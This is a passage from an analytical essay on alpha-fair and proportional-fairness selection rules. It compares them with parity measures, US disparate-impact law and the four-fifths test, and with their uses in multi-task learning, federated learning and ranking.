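When the number of places equals the number of qualified people, the two shares can be equal only if everyone who is qualified gets a place and nobody else does. Half of the protected group and 65 percent of the others would then be selected. Chen and colleagues argue that equalized odds is unsuitable in this situation because it rules out any adjustment for fairness. In the interview example, proportional fairness instead selects all 500 qualified applicants from the protected group and 167 unqualified ones from that group, but only 87 percent of the qualified applicants outside it.

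However, selecting exactly the qualified people, as an employer who aims for accuracy would, already implies some weight on fairness. With the illustrative baselines, it is the alpha-fair choice for interviews at an α of about 0.59. Maximising total utility would give the protected group far fewer interviews, turning away 192 of its 500 qualified applicants.

Equalized odds constrains selection more when there are fewer places than qualified people. At an overall selection rate of 25 percent, it requires selecting 20.8 percent of the protected group and 27.1 percent of everyone else. In the interview case, this corresponds to an α of about 0.66, compared with 0.73 for demographic parity. For mortgages, the values are 0.42 and 0.57. This fits the pattern Chen and colleagues describe, that equalized odds usually requires less emphasis on fairness than demographic parity. In the university case,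 even maximising total utility selects 66 percent of the qualified protected applicants and 32 percent of the other qualified ones.

Chen and colleagues say that equalized odds is no longer an interesting measure when there are many more places than qualified people, because nearly everyone who is qualified then gets one. They reach that conclusion by using only half of the standard definition. The full definition also requires equal selection rates among unqualified people. In the interview case, with an overall rate of 80 percent, proportional fairness selects every qualified applicant, but also 62 percent of the unqualified protected applicants and 41 percent of the unqualified others. Those two rates become equal when the employer interviews 75 percent of the protected group and 82.5 percent of everyone else. This selection is alpha-fair at about α = 0.8. The full definition therefore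 still distinguishes between selections here, and it is still met at a lower α than the α = 1 of proportional fairness.

### Predictive rate parity

The third measure is the fraction of selected people who were qualified. Predictive rate parity holds when this fraction is the same in both groups.

An employer can easily satisfy one of the three measures and fail the others. If an employer interviews 60 percent of each group in the example, it achieves demographic parity. But it then interviews all 500 qualified protected applicants and 1,200 of the 1,300 qualified others, so equalized odds fails. Predictive rate parity fails too, because 100 of the 600 protected interviewees are unqualified, while all the other interviewees are qualified.

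Such a conflict led to a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS unfair because it did not achieve equalized odds, while Northpointe, the company that made it, called it fair because it achieved predictive rate parity. Chen and colleagues hope a broader principle of justice could settle such disagreements.

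Their own results give little support to predictive rate parity. When places are scarce, the fraction of selected people who are qualified is nearly always 1 in both groups, so the measure is uninformative. When there are as many places as qualified people, satisfying it requires exactly the same selection as equalized odds. It becomes informative when there are more places than qualified people, but decision makers rarely want to select that many.

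At an overall selection rate of 80 percent, parity would require selecting two-thirds of the protected group and 86.7 percent of everyone else, so that 75 percent of those selected in each group were qualified. Under proportional fairness in the interview case, 62 percent of those selected from the protected group are qualified, compared with 82 percent of those selected from everyone else. Someone who saw only these two numbers might accuse the employer of holding protected applicants to a lower standard. This would be true in one sense, because ranking by a/b is designed to let people who have less to begin with be selected for a smaller benefit.

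Chen and colleagues suggest that parole could be an exception. If paroled prisoners from the protected group reoffend less often than others, the board may have been holding them to a stricter standard. With a larger α, the board would parole more of them, which would bring their predictive rate down towards everyone else's. This is a possible defence of the measure, but Chen and colleagues do not estimate what release or continued imprisonment is worth to anyone in the COMPAS data, so the original dispute remains unresolved.

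### What the model leaves out

Chen and colleagues conclude that demographic parity can correspond to an alpha-fair selection but may do less for the protected group than people want, and that equalized odds generally does less still. The theorems behind these conclusions are sound. But the ranges of benefits are stylised numbers that represent types of situation, not measurements, and the paper has no data on whom any bank, employer or university accepted or rejected. Its claim that proportional fairness "often" favours the protected group is therefore about the cases they plotted, not about how common this would be in practice.

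They chose evenly spread benefits to keep the analysis readable, and say that more realistic distributions give basically the same qualitative results, though they do not present that analysis. They also give each group a single baseline, so a wealthy member of the protected group counts as badly off and a poor person outside it counts as comfortable. The first theorem avoids this problem by using each person's own baseline, but an institution would have to find out those baselines.

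Another simplification, which matters most for loans, is that the model averages utility over the possible outcomes before taking the logarithm. Suppose two borrowers each have a baseline utility of 1. One is certain to gain 0.7. The other has an 80 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 percent chance of losing 0.5, so the expected gain is also 0.7. The model ranks them equally. If the bank instead took the logarithm of each possible outcome and then averaged, the risky loan would count only as much as a certain gain of 0.52. Someone who worries about evictions may well prefer this second method, which would lower the ranking of borrowers at risk of losing their homes.

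Later descriptions of the paper go further than its results. In a position paper for the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), Hooker writes that the original paper showed how a suitable α can yield a desired degree of parity across multiple groups at once. The original paper models only one protected group and leaves open, for future research, whether fairness in the whole population brings reasonable parity across all groups. In general, a single α cannot make all the rates equal. If the interview example had a second protected group with the same benefits as the first but a baseline of 0.75, that group would need an α of about 1.6 to match everyone else, while the first would still need 0.84.

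When places are limited, the approach cannot lead to "better outcomes for everyone", although Davis writes in *Tepper School Study Offers a Better Way to Make AI Fairer*, Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the work, that it can. In the interview example, moving from the largest total to proportional fairness gives 359 more protected applicants an interview, and 359 other people lose theirs.

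## What the result for groups depends on

In the interview example, 60 percent of applicants get a place. Proportional fairness selects 66.7 percent of the protected group, whose baseline utility is 0.5, and 56.7 percent of everyone else, whose baseline is 1. This result depends on numbers that somebody has to choose or measure, and fairly small changes to them can reverse it.

### Equal baselines

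If everyone had the same baseline of 1, whoever gained more would also add more to the score, whatever the value of α. Every alpha-fair rule would then select the same people as maximising total utility, which gives an interview to 30.8 percent of the protected group and 74.6 percent of everyone else.

Proportional fairness and maximising the total therefore differ only because the baselines are unequal. At α = 1, only the ratio of the baselines matters, so the others' baseline is set to 1 throughout the table.

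| Protected group's baseline | Protected group selected | Everyone else selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91.9% | 44.1% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| 0.58 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 30.8% | 74.6% |

The protected group has the higher selection rate only if its baseline is below about 58 percent of everyone else's. At equal selection rates, the last applicant selected from the protected group would gain 0.52 and the last selected from everyone else would gain 0.9, a ratio of about 0.58. Even a group that started 40 percent worse off than everyone else would have a slightly lower selection rate.

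### The choice of zero

Adding 1 to every utility in the interview example changes the two groups' selection rates from 66.7 and 56.7 percent to 46.8 and 66.6 percent, although nobody's situation is any different. Adding about 0.18 instead makes the rates exactly equal. Chen and colleagues allow such an upward shift of the scale, but this example does not need one.

Adding 1 to every utility affects the selection because it changes the ratio of the baselines from 0.5/1 to 1.5/2. As the added constant grows, the ratio approaches 1 and the selection approaches the one that maximises total utility. Subtracting 0.39 from every utility instead gives every protected applicant an interview. The choice of zero can thus produce the same range of results as the choice of α. Adding 1 has almost exactly the same effect as keeping the original scale and lowering α to 0.5, so we cannot infer much about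 an employer's priorities from its use of α = 1 unless we also know where it sets zero.

Shifting the scale only as far as necessary does not solve the problem, because a single applicant can determine how far that is. Suppose one of the 3,000 applicants would have a utility of −3 if rejected. Making that utility positive requires adding slightly more than 3 to everyone's, which lowers the protected group's selection rate to about 38 percent.

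A more principled approach would set the zero point according to what the numbers represent, but that can still leave a choice. Suppose utility is annual income, with baselines of $10,000 for protected applicants and $20,000 for the others. Zero income seems a natural zero point. If everyone also uses public services worth $10,000 a year, though, a full measure of living standards would raise the baselines to $20,000 and $30,000, and the selection rates would be 52.9 percent for the protected group and 63.5 percent for the others.

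Zero utility could also be set at the income a person needs to subsist. If that is $5,000 and utility is income above that, the baselines are $5,000 and $15,000, and the rates become 82.8 and 48.6 percent. This choice gives almost unlimited priority to anyone just above subsistence, which suits emergency aid better than job interviews. It also leaves the rule undefined for people below subsistence.

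Zero could also be the outcome of rejection, which leads to the same equal lottery that Nash's solution gave for places. Both groups then have the same expected selection rate, but only because the rule no longer depends on how well off anyone is.

Of these options, the full measure of living standards best fits the interview example, which aims to give weight to how well off people are. With these figures, it gives the protected group the lower selection rate. An employer with other figures could reach a different conclusion, but it should decide what counts as zero before looking at the selection rates.

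### Errors in the baselines and benefits

If the true baselines are 0.5 for the protected group and 1 for everyone else, but the employer records the protected group's as 0.6, the selection rates become 58.2 percent for the protected group and 60.9 percent for everyone else. About 85 people outside the group get interviews they would not have had if the employer had recorded the correct baseline. Overestimating the protected group's baseline by 16 percent is enough to remove the group's advantage.

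The error lowers the sum of logarithms, which the rule maximizes, by only as much as a 0.13 percent drop in everyone's utility would. When the two groups' rates are close, a small error can reverse which one is higher with little effect on overall welfare, so the order of the rates is not a reliable sign of whether the selection is good.

Errors in estimating the benefits matter in the same way, because the rule uses only the ratio of benefit to baseline. If the employer underestimates what protected applicants would gain by 20 percent, their selection rate falls to 56.2 percent and the rate for other applicants rises to 61.9 percent.

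Under other rules, the same kind of error can favour the disadvantaged group. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a decision maker who divides a resource so that two groups receive equal total benefits. If the predictions underestimate the disadvantaged group's benefits, that group gets more of the resource than its true benefits justify, at the other group's expense. When proportional fairness divides a good and all baselines are zero, such an error has no effect, because each person's share does not depend on their productivity. The combination of places and positive baselines makes underestimation harmful to the group.

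*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a widely used health care algorithm that was supposed to identify patients with high needs but used their past costs as a proxy, and so favoured white patients over Black patients. Someone estimating baselines for proportional fairness could make a similar mistake by using income as a proxy for living standards when one group has more debt or more relatives to support.

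Applicants would also have a reason to hide their advantages. In the original example, the last person selected gains 93 percent of their baseline. Someone with a baseline of 1 who would gain 0.6 gains only 60 percent, so they are not selected. If they hide enough savings that the employer records a baseline of 0.6, their gain appears to be 100 percent and they get an interview.

### Counting people or counting groups

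Chen and colleagues calculate proportional fairness by summing over individuals. Group membership affects the selection only because their model gives everyone in a group the same baseline. Chen and Hooker had earlier proposed that a social welfare function could bring equity to all groups, instead of reducing bias between a few chosen ones.

Wang and Chen propose a measure that does include groups. It first gives each group a score h, calculated from its members' utilities:

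h = the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α) if α is below 1,

h = the product of the utilities if α = 1,

h = (α − 1) divided by the sum of u^(1−α) if α is above 1.

It then applies the alpha-fair formula again, to the group scores. At α = 1, adding up log h gives the sum of everyone's log utility, so the grouping does not affect the result. Wang and Chen show that this is also true at α = 2 but at no other positive value.

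In other cases, the group labels can change the allocation. Suppose three people share three units of a good, and each person's utility is the amount they receive. Two of them belong to one group, and the third is alone in another. The ordinary alpha-fair rule gives everyone 1 unit at every α above zero. The two-level measure at α = 0.5 gives each member of the pair 0.84 units and the person alone 1.33.

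This difference grows as α approaches 1. At α = 0.99, each member of the pair gets 0.75 and the person alone gets 1.49. Close to α = 1, the measure ranks allocations by the sum of each group's *average* log utility, so a group of one counts as much as a group of two. At exactly α = 1, Wang and Chen define the group score as a product, which counts every person equally, and the allocation jumps to 1 unit each.

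At α = 1, group labels therefore don't affect the score because of how Wang and Chen chose to define it. Adding up the groups' average log utilities instead would give each group equal weight. In the interview example, this would select 97.2 percent of the protected group and 41.4 percent of everyone else.

Another approach averages utility within each group first, then takes the logarithm. Liang and Lu (2024) study rules of this type in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*. They imagine someone choosing rules for society without knowing who they will be. One lottery determines the person's group, and a second determines everything else about them. If the person is averse to risk only in the first lottery, they will apply a concave function, such as the logarithm, to each group's average utility and weight the results by group size.

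With logarithms, this rule ranks applicants by their gain divided by their group's average utility after the selection. In the interview example, it selects 61.3 percent of the protected group and 59.3 percent of the others. If everyone had a baseline of 1, it would select 45.4 and 67.3 percent, while maximising the total would select 30.8 and 74.6 percent. The protected group therefore gets extra places even when baselines are equal, because its members gain less from selection and so end up worse off on average.

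The two rules can also rank members of the same group differently. Suppose one protected applicant has a baseline utility of 3 and would gain 0.7, while another has a baseline of 0.2 and would gain 0.5. Taking the logarithm of the group's average utility favours the first applicant, because the larger gain raises the average more. Taking the logarithm of each person's utility favours the second, whose utility would rise by 250 percent, compared with 23 percent for the first. Counting individuals makes more sense if the reason for helping the group is that its members are poor, but someone who thinks that inequality between groups is itself unjust has a reason to count groups.

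### When parity leaves both groups worse off

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) criticises nearly all formal definitions of algorithmic fairness for requiring some benefit to be equal across people or groups while ignoring risk and overall welfare. It proposes evaluating algorithms with a social welfare function instead.

The strongest result of this kind is in Hu and Chen's *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019). They study a program that learns to accept or reject people, subject to a limit on how closely its scores may follow group membership. Tightening the limit makes the program fairer by this measure, but Hu and Chen prove that it can also lower both groups' acceptance rates while making the program less accurate. They found such cases when they tested the program on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, with men and women as the groups. In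 other cases, tightening the limit changed no one's outcome but still increased the program's training loss. A decision maker who always prefers the stricter limit will therefore sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for everyone.

In the interview example, the two groups' acceptance rates cannot both fall, because the number of places is fixed. Hu and Chen's result applies to decision makers who can accept fewer people overall, such as a lender that responds to a fairness requirement by making fewer loans. They also measure a group's welfare by its acceptance rate, which assumes that acceptance is always good for people.

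Without that assumption, parity can leave both groups worse off even when the number of places is fixed. In the mortgage example, suppose the bank approves 80 percent of each group. About 133 loans would then harm the protected borrowers who receive them. If the bank instead gave those loans to 133 rejected applicants outside the protected group, each of whom would gain at least 0.57, average utility would rise in both groups.

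In another example from Liang and Lu, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group need a treatment, and a doctor can observe only each patient's group. Treating everyone in the first group and no one in the second gives the right result for 80 percent of each. To satisfy equalized odds, the doctor would have to treat the same fraction of both groups. If the doctor treated half of each, only 50 percent of each group would get the right result. The example is extreme because a doctor would normally know more about a patient than their group.

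Liang and Lu also prove that for any of the usual parity requirements and any welfare function of their type, there is some population for which the two lead to different decisions. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that some value of α often gives equal selection rates, because a value that produces parity in one population will generally not produce it in another. Parity therefore cannot stand in for a fixed view about how much priority the worse-off should have. Liang and Lu conclude that parity needs a different justification, not that it is misguided.

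### Equal treatment, desert and accuracy

The main argument for accepting unequal selection rates is that they follow from giving weight to how well off people are. The individual version of proportional fairness does not aim at any particular rate. It favours a poor applicant outside the protected group over a rich one inside it if both would gain the same amount. If a larger share of one group is poor, that group will have a higher selection rate, other things being equal. Someone who objects to this result has to explain why the same percentage gain should count for less when it goes to a member of that group.

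One answer is that a selector should treat applicants equally, which means judging them by the same standard. In the interview example, a protected applicant who would gain 0.5 gets an interview, while someone outside the group who would gain 0.9 does not. A supporter of proportional fairness can reply that both applicants are judged by the same standard, a gain of at least 93 percent. Both descriptions are accurate. The disagreement is about whether an applicant's savings or family support should affect whether they get an interview.

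A second objection appeals to desert. Suppose two applicants have the same qualifications and would gain the same amount, but one has a higher baseline because she saved for ten years. Proportional fairness ranks her lower because of those savings. It would do the same if she had inherited the money, since the formula includes only the size of the baseline, not how she acquired it.

The objection from accuracy is weaker than it may look, because maximising total utility selects more unqualified applicants in the interview example (192) than proportional fairness does (167). Both rules depart from accuracy because they optimise for what applicants gain, not for who is qualified. Neither calculation includes the interests of the employer or its customers. For a surgeon's job, one would have to include the patients' utilities, and their interest in a competent surgeon would probably outweigh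 the differences between applicants' baselines.

Within each group, accuracy and welfare are roughly aligned in Chen and colleagues' model. Wilms and Heitz (2026) show in *Fairness vs Performance* that the two can conflict. They look for the best available combinations of a decision maker's own benefit and fairness between groups. These always involve a separate cut-off for each group, applied to people's chances of success. For some measures of fairness, achieving the best combination means selecting people in a group who are less likely to succeed over those who are more likely to.

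Another objection is that governments should deal with unequal baselines through taxes and benefits, leaving employers to hire whoever suits the job. If taxes and benefits made everyone's baseline equal, proportional fairness would select only 30.8 percent of the protected group. A person who accepts the rule because it counts welfare should accept that outcome too. Someone who still wants equal rates must have another reason, such as a belief that every group should be represented in good jobs.

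### The four-fifths test

In US employment law, unequal selection rates are covered by the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The table applies this test to the interview example, assuming that an agency would compare the protected group with everyone else.

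| Selection | Protected group | Everyone else | Lower rate divided by higher | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 66.7% | 56.7% | 0.85 | Yes |
| Largest total utility | 30.8% | 74.6% | 0.41 | No |
| Proportional fairness, 1 added to all utilities | 46.8% | 66.6% | 0.70 | No |
| Proportional fairness, protected baseline recorded as 0.6 | 58.2% | 60.9% | 0.96 | Yes |
| Logarithms of group averages | 61.3% | 59.3% | 0.97 | Yes |
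| α = 2 | 100% | 40% | 0.40 | No |

On the original scale, the selection passes for α between about 0.63 and 1.06. At α = 1, which is proportional fairness, it passes if the constant added to all utilities is between about −0.05 and 0.60. Proportional fairness is therefore close to the upper limit for α of about 1.06, above which the selection fails because too few people outside the protected group get interviews. Under this test, a low rate for a majority group can also make a selection fail.

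A selection process that passes may still have adverse impact under the guidelines, because smaller differences can also count if they are significant both statistically and in practice. With 3,000 applicants, a gap between 66.7 and 56.7 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

### The law in late 2026

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this covers practices that are neutral on their face but exclude more members of one group, unless the practices are related to the job. Lawyers call the unequal effect disparate impact. Under the statute as Congress amended it in 1991, a case has three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related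 and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The second step is a problem for proportional fairness. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) gives the legal test for any screening device as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. An applicant's baseline utility has little to do with what most jobs require. If ranking by percentage gain left white applicants or men with a much lower selection rate, the employer would find the ranking hard to defend.

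The Trump administration has tried to narrow the doctrine. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for unequal effects alone and push employers to decide by race. Under this reading, the law prohibits only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and tests and other requirements are presumed to be job-related. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

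According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders responded that the Supreme Court has long treated the rules on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. They criticised the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They have the better argument under existing precedent, although the current Court could change that precedent.

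Several agencies have already acted:

- The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action with effect from 6 July 2026. As Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains, employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.
- The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.
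- The federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations on 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* expects limited practical effects on private employers.
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

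The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths test. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the final rule is planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. Even then, the statute and *Griggs* would remain, and applicants could still sue employers themselves.

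The law on taking group membership into account is stricter. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The 1991 act also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

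Under these rules, it matters how an employer obtains the baselines. Giving every protected applicant a baseline of 0.5 and everyone else 1, as Chen and colleagues' simplified model does, would treat people differently because of their group. So would taking the logarithm of group averages or using the separate cut-offs that Wilms and Heitz describe. Courts have allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* notes that the rescission does not make such plans illegal. But an employer would now have to rely on case law alone.

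Measuring each applicant's own circumstances would avoid explicit group labels, but the employer's purpose would still matter. An employer who tried different values of α, or different zeros, until the racial balance looked right would be making the kind of decision at issue in *Ricci*. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a neutral rule as intentional discrimination if the aim is to change the racial balance. An employer would face less legal risk if it chose α and the zero in advance, for reasons unrelated to race or sex, but it might still have to explain to a court why an applicant's savings matter for the job.

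## Proportional fairness in machine learning

Researchers often train a machine-learning model for several aims with one set of parameters, and they have borrowed alpha-fair rules from network engineering to balance those aims. The "users" in these systems are often not people. In the table, a loss measures a model's errors, so lower is better.

| Use | "User" | Utility | Zero utility |
|---|---|---|---|
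| Training on several tasks | A task | How fast a training step reduces the task's loss | No change to the model |
| Training across many devices | A device or institution | A constant minus the loss on its data | A loss equal to the constant |
| Ranking | An item | Clicks or sales the ranking brings it | No clicks |
| Allocating on predictions | A patient | Benefit per unit of care, times the amount | No care |
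| Training language models | A person or group | A reward score for the model's answers | Arbitrary unless somebody sets it |

### Training one model on several tasks

A self-driving car has to find lanes, other vehicles and free space at the same time. One network for all three tasks needs less computation than three networks, but a change that helps with one task can make another worse. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats each training step as a bargain between tasks and calls this method Nash-MTL.

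Let g_i be the direction of change that reduces task i's loss fastest, with a length equal to that fastest rate. If the model moves one unit in direction d, task i's loss falls at the rate g_i · d, which is the length of g_i times the cosine of the angle between g_i and d. Nash-MTL chooses the direction that maximises

log(g_1 · d) + … + log(g_K · d).

The slope of this sum with respect to d is the sum of the terms g_i/(g_i · d). At the best direction, the slope has to point along d, since otherwise turning d slightly would raise the score. Apart from its length, d is therefore a weighted sum w_1 g_1 + … + w_K g_K, with

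w_i = 1/(g_i · d).

Substituting the weighted sum for d gives one equation for each task:

w_i × (w_1 g_i · g_1 + … + w_K g_i · g_K) = 1.

Each task's weight times its progress equals 1, much as each buyer in the equal-budget market spends 1. If the other tasks' directions reduce task i's progress, its weight rises to compensate. Navon and colleagues assume that no task's direction is a combination of the others', so that the weights are well defined.

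Suppose that one unit of movement can reduce the first task's loss by at most 1 and the second's by at most 10, and that the two tasks' best directions are 127 degrees apart.

| Rule | First task's progress | Second task's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.53 | 9.96 |
| Nash-MTL (α = 1) | 0.45 | 4.47 |
| α = 2 | 0.64 | 2.29 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the second task dominates and the first gets worse. With Nash-MTL, each task makes 45 percent of the progress it could make alone.

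This result does not depend on the units of the losses. Navon and colleagues consider scale invariance the only one of Nash's conditions that is not natural for this problem, but they defend it as useful. The example supports them, because if the second loss were measured in units ten times as large, its fastest rate would also be 1 and all four rules would choose Nash-MTL's direction. With two tasks, the choice of α matters only because the losses have different scales. Hooker's objection to scale invariance is also weaker here than in a hospital, since nobody knows how many units of error in estimating depth are as bad as one unit of error in recognising objects.

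The proportional fair scheduler takes past service into account by dividing by each user's running average. Nash-MTL is more limited because it solves a new bargaining problem at each step, so a task the model already does well counts as much in the next step as one it does badly. The resulting model may therefore not be proportionally fair, even though each step is.

### How well the bargaining weights work

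In Ban and Ji's *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, α can take any positive value. The weights become w_i = 1/(g_i · d)^α, so α = 1 gives Nash-MTL's equation and α = 0 would give equal weights. The next table shows how much worse each method did than separate models for each task, averaged over tasks. Negative numbers mean the shared model did better.

| Method | QM9 (11 properties of molecules) | NYUv2 (3 tasks on indoor scenes) | Cityscapes (2 tasks on street scenes) | CelebA (40 facial attributes) |
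|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 177.6% | 5.6% | 22.6% | 4.2% |
| Random weights | 203.8% | 7.8% | 24.4% | 1.5% |
| MGDA (close to max-min) | 120.5% | 1.4% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0% | −4.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Ban and Ji, α tuned | 57.9% | −4.7% | 5.2% | 0.4% |

Nash-MTL did much better than equal weights on the first three datasets, but its errors on QM9 were still far larger than those of separate models. On CelebA, it did worse than random weights.

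Navon and colleagues also trained a simulated robot on ten tasks, such as opening a window. Nash-MTL succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for separate networks and 49 percent for an ordinary shared network. Ban and Ji could not reproduce the 91 percent exactly and used another group's figure of 80 percent. That is close to the results they list for two rival methods, 83 percent, and for their own, 84 percent.

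Ban and Ji also varied α directly, which few researchers have done.

| α | NYUv2 | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.8% | 6.7% |
| 2 | −5.0% | 3.9% |
| 5 | −3.0% | 6.9% |
| 10 | −1.0% | 10.5% |

α = 2 was best on both datasets, and they recommend it for balanced performance. The evidence is modest, however. On NYUv2, their own method at α = 1 did 1.3 points worse than Nash-MTL, although the two methods solve the same equation in different ways. The gap between α = 1 and α = 2 was 2.2 points, so the way the software solves the equation matters more than half as much as the choice of α. Both methods also come with a similar proof that training approaches a point where no small change would help every task, so that guarantee gives no reason to prefer one α.

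Well-chosen fixed weights may make the bargaining unnecessary. Wang and Chen describe the evidence as mixed and cite two 2022 studies, led by Vitaly Kurin and Derrick Xin, which found that fixed weights matched or beat more elaborate methods when combined with standard regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). Fixed weights also take less computing time. In the robot experiment, Nash-MTL took 40.7 seconds per training episode, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary shared network. Recalculating the weights only every 100 steps cut Nash-MTL's time to 7.9 seconds, with a success rate of 87 percent.

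Later researchers have adapted the bargaining idea by changing the participants or their weights. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives tasks unequal bargaining weights, which is useful when some tasks only help with a main one. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies the same equation to "experts", the specialised parts of a single large model.

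### Training across many devices

In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. The standard method, FedAvg, minimises the average loss, so the model can work badly for participants whose data are unusual.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) adapted the alpha-fair formula to this problem. Its method, q-FFL, minimises the sum of

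f_i^(q+1)/(q+1),

where f_i is participant i's loss and q is zero or more. At q = 0 this is FedAvg. Raising q gives more weight to participants with large losses, and as q grows without limit the method minimises the largest loss.

The formula looks like the alpha-fair one with α = −q, but f_i is a cost, not a utility. Proportional fairness would correspond to q = −1, which q-FFL rightly excludes, since minimising the sum of the logarithms of losses would favour inequality. For example, losses of 1/3 and 2/3 have a smaller product than two losses of 1/2.

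*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) introduces PropFair, a method that turns each participant's loss f_i into a utility, M − f_i, where M is a chosen constant. PropFair then maximises the weighted sum of log(M − f_i). Each participant's weight is its share of the data, so a hospital with ten times as many records as another gets ten times the weight.

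M is the loss at which a participant's utility is zero. It also determines how much priority the worse-off get. Before weighting by data, each participant's influence on training is proportional to 1/(M − f_i), because of the slope of log(M − f_i). With losses of 0.5 and 1.5, the worse-off participant has three times the other's influence if M is 2, but only 1.29 times if M is 5 and 1.01 times if M is 100. A very large M therefore gives FedAvg again, just as adding a large constant to everyone's utility moved the interview example towards maximising the total.

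The logarithm is undefined for a loss above M, so Zhang and colleagues replace the curve with a straight line once M − f_i falls below 0.2. This caps the priority any participant can have, whereas the logarithm would give almost unlimited priority to a participant whose M − f_i is close to zero.

The experiments on PropFair used 10 participants for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 20 each for TinyImageNet and for predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy for the worst-off tenth of participants, in percent.

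| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.6, 53.5 | 29.9, 25.3 | 16.1, 11.8 | 50.5, 48.3 |
| Minimise the largest loss | 64.3, 56.2 | 30.3, 25.5 | 16.4, 12.3 | 52.5, 50.1 |
| q-FFL | 57.3, 47.3 | 28.5, 23.3 | 18.8, 13.1 | 50.7, 48.8 |
| PropFair | 64.8, 58.1 | 31.8, 28.9 | 18.0, 13.5 | 52.3, 49.8 |

PropFair did best for the worst-off on three datasets and had the highest average on two. These results support the method more strongly than they support the choice of α = 1. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of M and kept the best, which was 5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for the other datasets. Since M changes how much priority the worse-off get, they were tuning the degree of fairness even though α stayed at 1. They also did not try another α with the same definition of utility.

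The comparison with q-FFL is also hard to interpret. Its best setting was q = 0.1, which gives a participant with three times another's loss only 12 percent more weight. At that setting q-FFL is almost the same as FedAvg, yet its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was six points lower. Such a large difference probably comes from how the two algorithms update the model, not from their standards of fairness.

Zhang and colleagues also applied Kelly's test, using each participant's accuracy as its utility. On CIFAR-10, switching from PropFair's model to those of four other methods gave average proportional changes between −1.3 and −13 percent, all negative, as the test requires. On CIFAR-100, switching to a version of PropFair's model trained further to minimise the largest loss gave a change of +0.05 percent, so PropFair's model failed very narrowly. The test can only rule a model out, because nobody can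 check every alternative.

### Ranking items

An online shop or job board has limited space at the top of the page, and sellers or employers compete for it. Saito and Joachims proposed in 2022 that a ranking should maximise the product of the items' impacts, where an item's impact is, for example, its expected number of clicks.

Suppose 100 visitors each see one featured item. Item X would get a click from 80 percent of the first 50 visitors and 50 percent of the others. Item Y would get a click from 40 percent of each group.

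| Rule | X's clicks | Y's clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most clicks | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Equal exposure at random | 32.5 | 20 | 52.5 |
| Largest product | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Max-min fairness | 26.7 | 26.7 | 53.3 |

The product rule shows X to the first group and Y to the second. Compared with random equal exposure, X gains and Y loses nothing, because each item is shown to the visitors with whom it does relatively well. The proportional fair scheduler does the same with time slots.

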